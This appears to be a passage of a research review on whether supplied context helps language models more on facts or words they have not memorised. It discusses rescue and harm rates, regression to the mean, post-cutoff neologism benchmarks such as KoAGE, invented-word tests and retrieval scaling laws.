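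Education researchers have had a similar problem with the share of errors removed, which they call *normalized gain* and use to compare classes that began a course with different scores. *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2016) examined scores from 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses and found that the measure favours groups with high starting scores. It also cites a study in which men gained more than women by normalized gain but not by any other measure, including exams and course grades.

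Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. They suit a standard model from psychological testing, which *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies to language models. In that model, the log-odds of a correct answer are

a(θ − b),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If context acted like a fixed increase in ability worth one unit of log-odds, accuracy would rise from 5% to 13%, from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. The largest gain in points would go to items of middling difficulty, not to the ones the model knew least about.

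Each scale thus depends on an assumption about how context works, so a result that appears on only one scale is weak evidence about memory. In one of the experiments with models trained from scratch, discussed later, the comparison gives opposite results for likelihood and accuracy. The rescue and harm rates avoid much of this problem because they count what happened to wrong and right answers separately.

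### Differences that survive rescaling

Some differences in gain are too large for starting accuracy to explain. Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao (2026), in *TILES*, tested five models on 42 tasks that arise when a company upgrades its business software. They labelled each task by where its answer could come from: only the customer's own systems, public documentation, or the prompt itself. The models attempted the tasks with and without the 25 best-matching passages from a collection of notes about the customer's systems and the software.

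Passages raised scores by 64.3 points on tasks that depended on private facts, 18.1 on tasks covered by public documentation, and 0.5 on tasks that needed nothing beyond the prompt. Without passages, the models scored about 23% on the private tasks and, judging from the overall average, about 63% on the public ones. The passages therefore gained them more than 80% of the points they had been missing on private tasks and about half on public ones. On this evidence, context helps more when the model can't have the answer, even after allowing for the lower starting score.

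The labels are a strength because they don't depend on whether a model answered correctly. But the private tasks may also have had better passages, which can make a large difference. Reconciling records between systems started at 66.7% and gained 31.9 points, nearly reaching 100%, because the notes answered several of the questions directly. Writing code started at a similar 61.8% but gained only 7.8 points. The study is also small, and one company built the benchmark, the marking scheme and the retrieval system.

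Comparing models instead of tasks gives a different result. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 38.2 points and Claude Opus 4.8 gained 24.4, but all five models closed 62% to 74% of their distance to a perfect score. Sriram and colleagues conclude that Haiku gained more mostly because it started lower. On one group of tasks, the passages lowered Opus's score from 98.8% unaided to 90.8% but raised the other four models' scores.

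*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) found a sharper contrast between models on 250 questions about nuclear fusion. With evidence from a research agent, Gemma 4 rose from 34.7 to 48.5, closing 21% of its gap to full marks. GPT-5.4 rose from 63.2 to 63.9, closing 2%. The larger model may already have learned most of the relevant information in the literature. Or the answers to the questions it still got wrong may not be in the literature, in which case the 2% reflects the difficulty of those questions.

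Low initial accuracy doesn't guarantee a large gain either. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) measured gains from prompts optimised by language models, using six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 235 billion parameters. It found no significant correlation between a model's gain and its initial accuracy. The equation predicts smaller gains at higher initial accuracy only if r and h stay the same. A weak model has more errors to correct but may also make poorer use of the text, and the two effects can cancel out.

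### Sorting by the answers themselves

The baseline becomes much more extreme when researchers sort items by the same closed-book answers they use to calculate A0. The gain is then −h for "memorised" items and r for the others, a difference of r + h.

Even text that has no effect can produce a large gain difference in this way. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly on any attempt. A researcher asks them all once, calls the 500 or so that it gets right "memorised", then adds a useless passage and asks all 1,000 again. The model now gets about 250 of the "memorised" questions wrong and about 250 of the others right. The passage seems to have lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points in the first group and raised it by 50 in the second, a gain difference of 100 points.

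Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. An item picked for an unusually good or bad result tends to give a more ordinary one next time. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) shows a related effect. It dropped multiple-choice items that a model could answer without the relevant text. On the remaining items, accuracy without the text was 20.9% to 24.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because the screening had also removed lucky guesses.

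*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) shows a similar pattern between two versions of a model, with no added context. Cacioli asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, the same 2,000 exam questions ten times. Llama 3.1's overall accuracy was only 1.6 points higher. Of the questions that Llama 3 answered correctly at most twice, 163 improved reliably and none got worse. Of those it answered correctly at least eight times, 105 got worse and none improved.

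Some of that asymmetry comes from the analysis, which excluded questions that both versions always got wrong or always got right. A question that Llama 3 never answered correctly stayed in only if Llama 3.1 sometimes got it right. The two versions do differ, so chance doesn't explain all the changes. But if researchers had added a passage instead of changing the model, they could easily have taken the same numbers as evidence that context helps with missing knowledge.

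Repeated attempts reduce the problem. When Cacioli compared single answers from the two Llama versions, 329 questions changed between right and wrong, but 83 of them showed no reliable change over ten attempts. A study can use one set of attempts to sort the items and a fresh set to measure closed-book accuracy. In the imaginary example, both groups would then start at 50% and neither would gain. But fresh attempts don't remove the effect of real differences in starting accuracy, so the earlier baseline still applies.

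### Help where nothing was missing

Context can also raise scores on items that had no gap to fill. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,218 messages from ten people's conversations with an AI companion. It uses "memory" to mean things said earlier in a conversation, not knowledge in a model's parameters, but the same arithmetic applies here.

In a random sample of 1,169 user messages, 3.4% needed anything from outside the current thread. The researchers had a model reply to each message twice, once with the three preceding messages in the prompt and once with the messages recorded as relevant. They scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how well its content matched a reference reply. The average score was 0.108 higher with the recorded messages than with the three preceding ones.

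Behnam and colleagues split this gain using

Δ = πγ₁ + (1 − π)γ₀,

where π is the share of messages that needed the past, γ₁ is the average gain on those messages, and γ₀ is the average gain on the rest. The values were π = 0.034, γ₁ = 0.125 and γ₀ = 0.107. Messages that needed the past contributed 0.004 to the overall gain and the others contributed 0.104, so 96% of the benefit went to messages that needed nothing from earlier conversations. The recorded context also included recent messages that the reference replies had used, and these helped whether or not the user was referring to something older. The two prompts had different headings as well, which may account for some of the gain.

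The overall gain of 0.108 doesn't by itself show that the companion needed a better memory, because it could have come entirely from messages that needed the past or entirely from the others. Labeling each message separates the two groups, and their average gains were close: 0.125 for messages that needed the past, of which there were only 40, and 0.107 for the others. But the gain was 0.455 among 167 messages whose reference replies depended on older material, including many messages that the researchers had searched for specially. The result can therefore change severalfold depending on how a study defines "needed".

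Even when a model has memorised a fact, a passage about it could help by clarifying what the question means or what form the answer should take. If passages helped equally in this way with unmemorised facts, they would raise the context gain for reasons unrelated to missing knowledge.

### The practical benefit is real

The larger gain is still real, whatever its cause. If a context sentence adds 12 correct answers per 100 unmemorised idioms and 2 per 100 memorised ones, that difference matters to someone deciding where to use a limited number of searches.

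Defenders of the gap-filling view can also reply that a model has more room to improve on unmemorised items because it lacks the knowledge to answer them, and context corrects some of the resulting errors. This is a fair reading, and when the context contains the answer, it holds even if context corrects the same share of errors on memorised and unmemorised items. But items with confusing wording or unusually tempting wrong options would also start with low accuracy and gain more, so we can't conclude from the difference in gains alone that missing knowledge caused the errors.

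Rescue rates separate the three views better. If context helps recall, cues should have higher rescue rates on memorised items. If context and stored knowledge compete, correct text should have lower rescue rates where the model firmly stores a wrong answer. The gap-filling view requires neither difference.

### Designing a fair test

A fair test needs a measure of memorisation that doesn't use the closed-book answers or the supplied context. For example, it could check whether the model can complete an idiom's last word, or whether an item was in the model's training data, if that data is known exactly. Both the memorised and unmemorised groups should contain some items that the model gets right and some that it gets wrong, and the model should attempt each item several times.

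The groups should also be equally difficult apart from the effect of memorisation. It would be safer to estimate difficulty with other models, ideally ones that have memorised neither group, than with the tested model's own accuracy. Matching on that accuracy would pair unusually hard memorised items with unusually easy unmemorised ones, which would bring back regression to the mean. The passages should also match in length, clarity and whether they state the answer. If a small model that stores very little knowledge answers more accurately with one group's passages, those passages are probably easier.

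Matching is impossible if the groups barely overlap. *OenoBench* (2026), a set of questions about wine, compares questions that models can answer closed-book with questions that depend on a source, within four levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, models scored 26.4 points higher on the closed-book questions, so difficulty didn't explain the whole gap in accuracy. But the easiest level had 680 closed-book questions and only 13 that depended on a source, too few for a useful comparison.

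Each item should then be tested alone, with its own passage, and with another item's passage. The mismatched passage controls for the effect of a longer prompt. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends random text of equal length for this purpose, and *RAVENEA* (2025) used random letters and unrelated documents as controls in a study of images from different cultures.

*The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) shows why the control matters. O'Hare gave a model questions about a specialised collection of notes and had another model score its answers from 0 to 5. The right notes raised the average score by 0.81 compared with no notes, and notes about other topics raised it by 0.63, though the answers without notes came from runs with a tighter length limit. When he compared the two kinds of notes directly, the right notes scored 0.15 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.45.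 The content may still have mattered, because the wrong notes contained 29% of the names that O'Hare used to check for overlap with the expected topic, against 86% for the right notes, so a control passage needs a check for leaked answers.

The instructions must also stay the same in every condition. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the context. When the passages were off topic, the model declined to answer all 147 questions, so it scored zero. With no passages and a different instruction, it scored 83.7%. That gap mostly measures how well the model followed the instruction. A prompt for this test should let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge.

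For each item, researchers should record whether the passage corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one, then compare the rates r and h between the groups. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) paired answers this way on 38,627 questions, but it tested an added memory module, not text in a prompt. Subtracting the rates measured with mismatched passages would isolate the effect of the relevant information.

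The main practical obstacle is that models get few memorised items wrong. Estimating a rescue rate of around 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 wrong closed-book answers. At Qwen's accuracy, getting that many would take roughly 410 unmemorised English idioms or 1,400 memorised ones. After filtering, Kim and colleagues had about 1,900 English idioms that Qwen had memorised, but some lacked an example sentence.

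## Words that appeared after training ended

A word that first appeared after a model's training cutoff is better evidence of missing knowledge than a wrong answer, because models often fail to recall facts they store. The word's date also doesn't depend on the model's answers, so sorting by date avoids regression to the mean.

### What a date can rule out

A model may be able to answer a question about something newer than its training text. *LUMOS* (2026) includes questions chosen only because they postdate a model's training cutoff. An OLMo 2 model correctly answered 24.6% of one such set and 47.5% of another, compared with 70–76% of questions on material it had seen. The model could probably answer some of the new questions from older knowledge.

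*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) also shows that older knowledge helps with new events. The researchers gave six small models extra training, then asked them about news pages published after all of the training text. Five of the six did better than they had before the extra training.

New words often have familiar parts. One Korean coinage from 2026 in *KoAGE* translates literally as "heat-wave pauper", which helps a reader guess its meaning. *Gapbunssa*, a sudden awkward silence, is much harder to guess because it keeps only one syllable from each of three words. Among words that appeared after their training cutoffs, proprietary models correctly defined 19.5% of the most transparent ones, 4.8% of the moderately transparent ones and 1.9% of the opaque ones. The models seem to have inferred meanings from the parts, since leaked training text should have helped with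 opaque words too.

The dates of many words may also be too late, because the researchers relied on the earliest use they could find. Such an error could put a word the model has seen into the "new" group. In an early check of 100 entries, a person found an older use for 16. The researchers then searched more deeply, and their dates agree with lexicographers' to within a year for 90% of the words they could check. For models with no published cutoff, they used the release month, which is the safer choice.

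Two OpenAI models show how much the date reveals. The table gives the share of web-collected words that each defined correctly from the word alone, by the year the word first appeared:

| Model (cutoff) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (September 2024) | 65% | 58% | 46% | 35% | 28% | 23% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 sol (February 2026) | 69% | 64% | 56% | 56% | 57% | 42% | 26% |

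GPT-5.6 sol's lead over GPT-5 grows from 4 points on words from 2020 to 29 on words from 2024, then shrinks to 2 on words from 2026. Both models were tested on the same words, so differences in difficulty can't explain this pattern. The likely reason is GPT-5.6 sol's later training cutoff. But GPT-5's accuracy falls well before its own cutoff and hardly changes after it, so it probably never learned many of the words that appeared in the year or two before that cutoff.

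### One usage sentence

*KoAGE* tests 21 models on words that first appeared in 2020 or later. Each model defines each word in one sentence, either from the word alone or with one real example of its use. Another model compares the definition with a reference and marks it exact, partly right or wrong. The results below count only exact definitions. The last column shows the gain divided by the closed-book error rate, as in the previous section.

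| Models | Words | Word alone | With sentence | Gain (points) | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 proprietary | Before cutoff | 34.7% | 51.7% | 17.0 | 26% |
| 13 proprietary | After cutoff | 11.1% | 31.2% | 20.1 | 23% |
| 8 open-weight | Before cutoff | 11.1% | 31.4% | 20.3 | 23% |
| 8 open-weight | After cutoff | 1.1% | 15.3% | 14.2 | 14% |

The proprietary models gained 3.1 points more on new words than on old ones, as the gap-filling view predicts, but the open-weight models gained 6.1 points less. Even the proprietary result is weak support, because those models started 23.6 points lower on new words and so had more errors to correct. If the sentence had removed the same share of errors as it did on old words, they would have gained 23 points instead of 20.

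The gains also varied a lot from model to model. Eight of the 13 proprietary models gained more on new words than on old ones, as did two of the eight open-weight models. Gemini 3 Flash gained 7 points on old words and 26 on new ones, while GPT-5.4 mini gained 25 on old words and 17 on new ones. There are few new words on which to test the newest models. GPT-5.6 sol had 53 with a usage sentence, so its accuracy on them has a margin of error of about 13 points.

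When proprietary models were given a usage sentence for words they could not define without one, they defined 39.8% of the old words and 25.8% of the new ones exactly. The sentence helped more often with old words, which the models might have stored something about. This favours the view that context helps models use what they store.

Two entries in another dataset, *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), show why stored knowledge might matter here. *Jaseomang* is a police station's internal communications network. In its example sentence, emergency calls spread through it before any of the station's other networks, so a reader could work out the meaning. The example for *ohaun*, which is short for "today's daily exercise", describes it only as having become a keyword among young people seeking self-esteem and a sense of achievement. That might remind someone who has seen the word before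 of its meaning, but it would give a newcomer little help.

Still, old and new words differ in other ways that could produce the same gap:

- A model that fails once on an old word may succeed on a second try without any help. When the researchers reran four models with randomness turned off, 12–21% of individual scores changed. Models know more of the old words, so more of their failures on those words are probably near misses.
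- Most of the old words come from lexicographers' annual lists, which end in 2024. For a model with a cutoff in 2025 or later, all the new words come from web searches. Web-search words were harder even when they predated the cutoff. With a sentence, proprietary models defined 45.2% of them, compared with 51.4% of the listed words.
- A sentence written in 2026 may refer to events that a model has never heard of, so it could be harder to understand even if the model had stored the word.

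*ScholarCatalyst* (2026) found a similar problem with research papers. It compared papers from before and after models' cutoffs, matched by subject, and its search task was easier on the later papers for every system. A basic search program, for example, found 63% of the target papers for the later set and 49% for the earlier one. The researchers therefore compared each model with that program within the same period. *KoAGE* could do something similar by testing its usage sentences on a model whose training ended before any of the words appeared. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a cutoff in September 2021, comes close to meeting that condition, but it defined only about 6% of the words even when given a sentence.

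Differences in the instructions may partly explain the open-weight results. The word-only prompt includes instructions not to guess and to answer "don't know" if the model doesn't know the word. The prompt with a sentence includes an instruction to use it, and allows "don't know" only if the sentence doesn't reveal the meaning. EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, defined 1.2% of old words without a sentence, although the smaller and earlier EXAONE 3.5 defined 18.4%. EXAONE 4.0 probably answered "don't know" for many words it partly knew. Its 28-point gain on old words would then come largely from the looser instructions, which would also help explain why open-weight models gained more on old words.

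### Choosing a word and looking it up

Models did much better in another *KoAGE* task, where they picked the missing word in a sentence from four options. Proprietary models chose correctly 85.9% of the time for words they could not define alone. The task was not trivial, because the wrong options included a near-synonym that did not fit the sentence and another new word formed in the same way. But models scored at most 40% when they had to give definitions, so multiple-choice results, such as those for idioms, can greatly overstate what a model has learned from a sentence.

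Text that explains a word helps more than an example of its use. On words that appeared after its training cutoff, GPT-5.6 sol defined 23% without context, 42% with a usage sentence and 70% with web search. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 11% to 42% and then 65%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 15% to 17% and then 52%. This is the study's clearest example of context filling a gap in knowledge, because the models could not have learned these words in training and search could return their definitions. The sample is small, at 46 to 55 words per model, and the researchers did not test search on old words, so the gains from search on new and old words cannot be compared.

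### How a word was built

*KoAGE* leaves out old words with new meanings because it is hard to date a meaning. In its closest test of competition, a model chooses among explanations of how a word was formed. For example, *hokangseu*, a hotel holiday, is a blend of "hotel" and the French *vacances*. The model answers once from the word alone and once with a definition, which the researchers reworded to remove hints about the word's formation.

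The definition raised proprietary models' accuracy from 53.9% to 57.2% on old words and from 48.5% to 59.3% on new ones, gains of 3.3 and 10.8 points. Twelve of the 13 models gained more on new words. The open-weight models lost 1.4 points on old words and gained 4.0 on new ones.

The greater room for improvement on new words explains only a small part of their larger gain. The definition corrected about 26% of wrong answers on old words and 35% on new ones, and it turned about 16% of right answers wrong on old words and 15% on new ones. If the rates for old words had applied to new ones, the gains would have differed by about 2 points instead of 7.5. The mix of word types doesn't explain the difference either, since accuracy with a definition remained higher on new words after the researchers adjusted for word type.

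However, the size of the difference is uncertain. Solar Pro 4 gained 34.6 points on just 52 new words, and without it the average gain on new words falls to 8.8 points. The effect doesn't begin sharply at the cutoff. Across all the proprietary models' answers, the share that changed from wrong to right was 11.5% for words at least three years old at the cutoff, and 14.3% for both words from the cutoff year and words after the cutoff. These pooled figures are hard to compare, because over a third of the answers for new words come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is poor at this task.

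The researchers conclude that a model's existing analysis of a familiar word interferes with its use of even the correct definition, which would be competition. They support this by splitting the old words further. The definition added 5.3 points for words a model could not define and 0.2 for words it could. But a model that already knows a word's meaning learns nothing from its definition, so gap-filling would produce the same result without any interference.

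To show competition, the researchers would need evidence that models stored a wrong analysis and kept it after reading the correct information. When they added a word's correct components to its definition, GPT-5.6 sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3 Flash corrected only 20–31% of the old words they had still got wrong with the definition alone. Some errors therefore persisted, but many were on boundaries between categories where human annotators also disagree. The extra information also lowered Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy from 80.9% to 70.6%. Confusion about the categories seems at least as likely an explanation as a firmly stored mistake.

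In one task, a usage sentence helped with more old words than new ones, while in the other, a definition corrected more errors on new words. One possible explanation is that a sentence often works as a cue, which is more useful to a model that has seen the word in training, while a definition supplies the meaning, which is more useful to one that hasn't. This is a guess, because the tasks also require different things of the model.

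### Other collections of new words

*KoNeoBench* has 1,785 Korean words that first appeared in the news between 2020 and 2024. Lexicographers chose and defined them. Nine models then defined each word with and without an example sentence, and Gemini scored the definitions out of 10. The example raised the average score from 5.93 to 7.18. Without it, scores fell steadily as the words got newer. The decline was smaller with the example, so examples helped more with newer words, as the gap-filling view predicts.

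Most of the models came out after most of the words, and Lee and colleagues did not separate the words by each model's training cutoff. Their newer words are probably rarer in the training text but not absent from it. The scoring awards three points for style and two for matching the reference's tone, even when the definition and the reference are both neutral. A tidy but wrong definition could therefore score 5, which compresses differences in knowledge into the upper half of the scale. The weakest model, Solar-10.7B, gained only 0.91 points, the least of the nine, despite having the most room to improve.

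Familiar word parts could also mislead the models. GPT-5.4 broke *ohaun* down as "today", "lower body" and "exercise". It read a word built from "hell" and KOSDAQ, the Korean stock index, as a combination of "health" and "doctor". So a model can start with a wrong idea of a word even when it has no stored meaning for it.

*CNeo-Bench* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 on 1,058 Chinese words and phrases that all three had failed to define. The models could define 37–50% of them when given one sentence that used the term, and 53–67% when given three. The researchers suggest that the models already had the knowledge but needed context to activate it.

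Their results fit that explanation but don't require it. Zhao and colleagues didn't date the words, so the models may never have seen some of them. A language model that could see the definitions also wrote the sentences, which probably made them more revealing than ordinary examples. In *KoAGE*, a sentence allowed proprietary models to define about a quarter of the words they could not have stored. Some of the recovery in Chinese probably also comes from inferring meanings from the sentences.

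### Invented words

Researchers can avoid doubt about when words first appeared by inventing them. *WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) does this with sentences whose meaning depends on one key word. In one, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", and the model has to decide who "they" are. *WinoDict* replaces "feared" with "plested" and supplies a definition of "to plest". Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

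They also added definitions to the original sentences, and gave familiar words new meanings in a third version. The results for Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and five worked examples in the prompt, were:

| Key word | No definition | Definition before the sentence | Definition after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 52.0% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| Original | 95.6% | 85.5% | 93.8% |
| Familiar, with a new meaning | 51.1% | 66.1% | 75.6% |

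Adding the definition to the prompt raised PaLM's accuracy by up to 26.6 points for invented words and slightly lowered it for the original words, which the model knew. This is the simplest case of context filling a gap in knowledge, because without the definition the model could only guess. The size of the difference between the two effects means little, since PaLM had almost no room to improve on the original words. The definition closed only about 60% of the accuracy gap between invented and original words, which is more informative because it shows that having a definition in the prompt was not as good as knowing the word.

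Familiar words with new meanings were harder than invented ones, which suggests that the old meaning interferes somewhat. The gap was 3 points when the definition came after the sentence and 6 when it came before. In a second, larger set of sentences, the gaps were 8 and 2 points, respectively. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that process images. After learning invented names for objects, the models used them least for familiar objects, which already had names, and most for unfamiliar ones.

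Invented words have their own weakness, since a word like "to plest" is only a new label for fear. A model that has learned the concept can substitute the ordinary word, and PaLM did even better (88.4%) when it received a synonym instead of a definition. Eisenschlos and colleagues also tried twenty examples using concepts with no single English word, such as the Spanish *estrenar*, to wear something for the first time. PaLM scored 76% on these, so it was not relying entirely on substitution.

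The form of an invented word can also suggest a meaning or a part of speech, according to *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025). *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) guards against this by using invented words in pairs and swapping their roles, so a model that just prefers one word does badly.

### New facts and changed facts

New facts allow the same comparison as new words, and changed facts also test how context competes with what a model learned in training. *EvoWiki* (2024) sorts questions by whether the facts they ask about are stable, have changed since the models' training, or are new. Without context, a Llama model correctly answered 31.6% of the questions about stable facts, 7.0% of those about changed facts and 10.8% of those about new facts. A Mistral model showed the same pattern.

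Given a passage containing the right answer, the models did well on all three kinds of question, but significantly worse on changed facts than on the others. Without the passage, their accuracy was similarly low on changed and new facts, so room for improvement can't explain why the passage helped less with changed ones. The likely reason is that the models had stored an outdated answer for the changed facts and nothing for the new ones. Passages about changed facts may also be harder to read, for instance if they mention both the old answer and the new one. Even so, this is better evidence of competition between stored knowledge and context than most of the experiments with false statements, because the context here was correct and stored knowledge still seems to have reduced its benefit.

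## Models trained from scratch with known data

Dates and word frequencies are only indirect evidence of what a model was trained on. Researchers who train a model themselves know what text it was trained on and can change it. They can train the same design on more text or less, repeat one fact and leave out another, or hold documents back to use later as context. The drawback is that these models are usually much smaller than commercial ones and are trained on far less text.

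*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) shows how precisely researchers can control what a model sees in training. Wei and colleagues inserted biographies, book passages and test questions, including some from PopQA, into the web text they used to train models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They randomly chose how often each item appeared, from 0 to 256 times. The questions a model saw should therefore be no easier on average than those it didn't see, which sorting questions by popularity or date can't guarantee. They studied memorisation rather than retrieval, but giving their models a passage with each question would come close to the fair test described earlier.

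Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied retrieval in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, but they varied how much text the model was trained on, not which facts that text contained.

### Varying the training text and the search collection

They trained models with the open OLMo-2 design at six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters. All the training text came from one web collection, DCLM, and no model was trained on more than 100 billion tokens. They also built search collections of up to 20 billion tokens from DCLM. In the main experiment, these contained only text that the model had not trained on. For each question, a search program added the five best-matching passages to the prompt.

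The 30-million-parameter model was trained on at most 4.5 billion tokens and searched at most 0.6 billion. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, was trained on at most 75 billion tokens, which is only 25 per parameter, compared with 150 for the three smallest models. The study therefore did not test a 3-billion-parameter model trained as thoroughly for its size as the small ones.

The nine benchmarks cover school science (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, OpenBookQA and SciQ), common sense and reasoning (CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and StrategyQA), and short factual questions (Natural Questions and SimpleQA). The main measure is *perplexity* on the correct answer, which falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability. A model that gives every character of the answer a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

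### The fitted law

Singh and colleagues first fitted a formula for perplexity without retrieval:

P(N, D) = A(N/10⁹)^(−α) + B(D/10⁹)^(−β) + L₀

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as the model grows, the second shrinks as it reads more, and L₀ is a floor that neither can lower. They then subtracted a term for retrieval, where R is the number of tokens in the search collection:

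L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × (N/10⁹)^(−δ) × ((D/N)/10)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

For a model with 1 billion parameters and ten training tokens per parameter, the next two factors equal one, so C sets the size of the gain. Because of the logarithm, each addition to the collection helps less than the one before, and η determines how early the benefit starts.

If the exponents δ and ζ were both zero, retrieval would lower perplexity equally for every model. A positive δ means smaller models gain more, and a positive ζ means models with less training per parameter gain more. On Natural Questions, δ is 0.604 and ζ is 0.258. A model a tenth of the size, with the same training per parameter, would therefore gain about four times as much. Ten times as much training per parameter would cut the gain by 45%.

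Both exponents are positive on seven of the nine benchmarks, although ζ could be zero on SciQ. Both are negative on CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA. The exponents describe how the gain changes between models, not its size. HellaSwag has the highest δ, but with 20 billion tokens to search, the formula gives the 1-billion-parameter model a gain of only about 0.002, compared with 0.22 on Natural Questions.

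The gap-filling view predicts a positive ζ, since a model trained on less text should be missing more knowledge. But ζ contributes little to the fit. A formula with the same retrieval gain for every model has an average error of 7.04%. Letting the gain depend on training per parameter lowers the error only to 6.98%, while letting it depend on model size lowers it to 6.67%. Letting it depend on both lowers the error to 6.29%.

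Surprisingly, a collection with only one token per model parameter already provided 91% of the largest observed gain at the median. For the smallest model, that is 30 million tokens, or roughly 300 novels. A sample of the web that small can't often contain the answer to a particular trivia question. Singh and colleagues examined some of the retrieved passages and found that they often matched the topic of a factual question without stating the answer. Some of the gain in perplexity probably comes from related vocabulary or a longer prompt. The study didn't include a condition with mismatched passages, which would have measured this.

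### Why likelihood and accuracy disagree

The pattern reverses when the measure is accuracy. On all six multiple-choice benchmarks with usable results, larger models and those with more training per parameter gained more. On ARC Challenge, for example, the fitted exponents imply that ten times as much training per parameter reduces the gain in perplexity by 31% but makes the gain in accuracy 6.6 times as large.

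Both can be true because perplexity depends only on the correct answer, while accuracy depends on whether that answer beats the others. Suppose a question has two options, and a small and a large model give them these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| | Correct option | Wrong option | Correct option's share of the two | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, question only | 2% | 4% | 33% | Wrong |
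| Small model, with passage | 6% | 12% | 33% | Wrong |
| Large model, question only | 20% | 25% | 44% | Wrong |
| Large model, with passage | 24% | 16% | 60% | Right |

The passage triples the small model's probability for the correct option but raises the large model's by only a fifth, so the small model gains far more as measured by perplexity. But the passage also triples the small model's probability for the wrong option, so the small model's choice stays the same, while the large model switches to the right answer. This could happen if both models respond to the passage's subject but only the large model responds to what the passage says about it.

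Accuracy is all-or-nothing, so it ignores any improvement too small to change the model's choice. To check whether this causes the reversal, Singh and colleagues also measured Brier loss, which converts the options' probabilities into shares, as in the fourth column of the table, and adds up the squared distances from a perfect answer. On five of the six benchmarks, the exponents for Brier loss had the same signs as those for accuracy. The reversal therefore appears once the correct answer is compared with the wrong ones, even without all-or-nothing scoring. CommonsenseQA showed no reversal, as the larger and better-trained models gained more on both measures.

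Neither result isolates the effect of missing knowledge. A model trained on less text has learned fewer facts, but it is also worse at reading comprehension, which could explain its smaller gain in accuracy. It also starts with higher perplexity, which leaves more room for improvement. The accuracy results omit the two benchmarks that depend most on factual recall, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, because the models' exact-match scores there hardly varied.

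### Retrieving text the model has already read

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues filled the search collection with text from the model's own training data. For the three largest models, this text gave 72–92% of the reduction in perplexity that unseen text had produced. This suggests that context does more than supply missing information, that models don't store everything they read, or both. The extra benefit of unseen text was largest in models with little training and generally approached zero as training per parameter increased.

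This fits the access view. The passages contained only text the model had been trained on, so most of their benefit can't have depended on new text. Frontier models' failures to recall facts they encode also fit this view, as do small models' failures to reverse relations they have learned.

However, a model may have read a passage without storing it. In Wei and colleagues' models, storage was uneven. Inserting a Wikipedia passage four times made it measurably more predictable to the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, but a clear difference in word-for-word recall appeared only at 16 insertions. The same passage was memorised less strongly when the rest of the training text was five times as long. A 1-billion-parameter model that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training no longer had them memorised at the end. Yet a single insertion of a PopQA question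 raised accuracy on such questions. So if a model does better with a passage in context that it read once in training, the passage may be helping it recall a stored fact or supplying one it forgot.

Unseen documents may also contain few unseen facts. Both collections came from the same web data, so a page the model wasn't trained on may repeat facts from pages it was trained on. This becomes more likely as training continues, which could explain why the advantage of unseen text shrinks. Part of the gain may also come from having any text on the right topic in the prompt, which seen and unseen passages would provide equally. Without mismatched passages, we can't tell how much of the 72–92% each explanation accounts for.

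A stronger test would check whether the model had stored each retrieved fact, for instance by having it continue the original passage. The test could then compare how much retrieval helps with facts the model had stored, facts it was trained on but did not retain, and facts it was never trained on.

### The same experiment with larger models

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) had already tried retrieval from training data with much larger models in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*. They trained five models, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and let them search the datasets the training text came from. The following results are for MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions.

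| Parameters | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Gain (points) | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 11.9 | 23% |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 9.2 | 23% |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 7.9 | 23% |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 6.7 | 23% |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 5.5 | 23% |

The gain from retrieval fell by more than half from the smallest model to the largest, but the share of errors removed did not change. Larger models gained less because they made fewer errors, and they may have used the passages slightly better. Fang and colleagues assume that no model can score above about 94% on MMLU. Under that assumption, retrieval removed 26% of the avoidable errors for the smallest model and 31% for the largest.

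The smaller models had not trained on all of the text they could search, so Fang and colleagues let the smallest model search only the exact text it had trained on. Its accuracy was 58.6%, which preserves 83% of its gain from the full collection. That share is within the range that Singh and colleagues found for perplexity.

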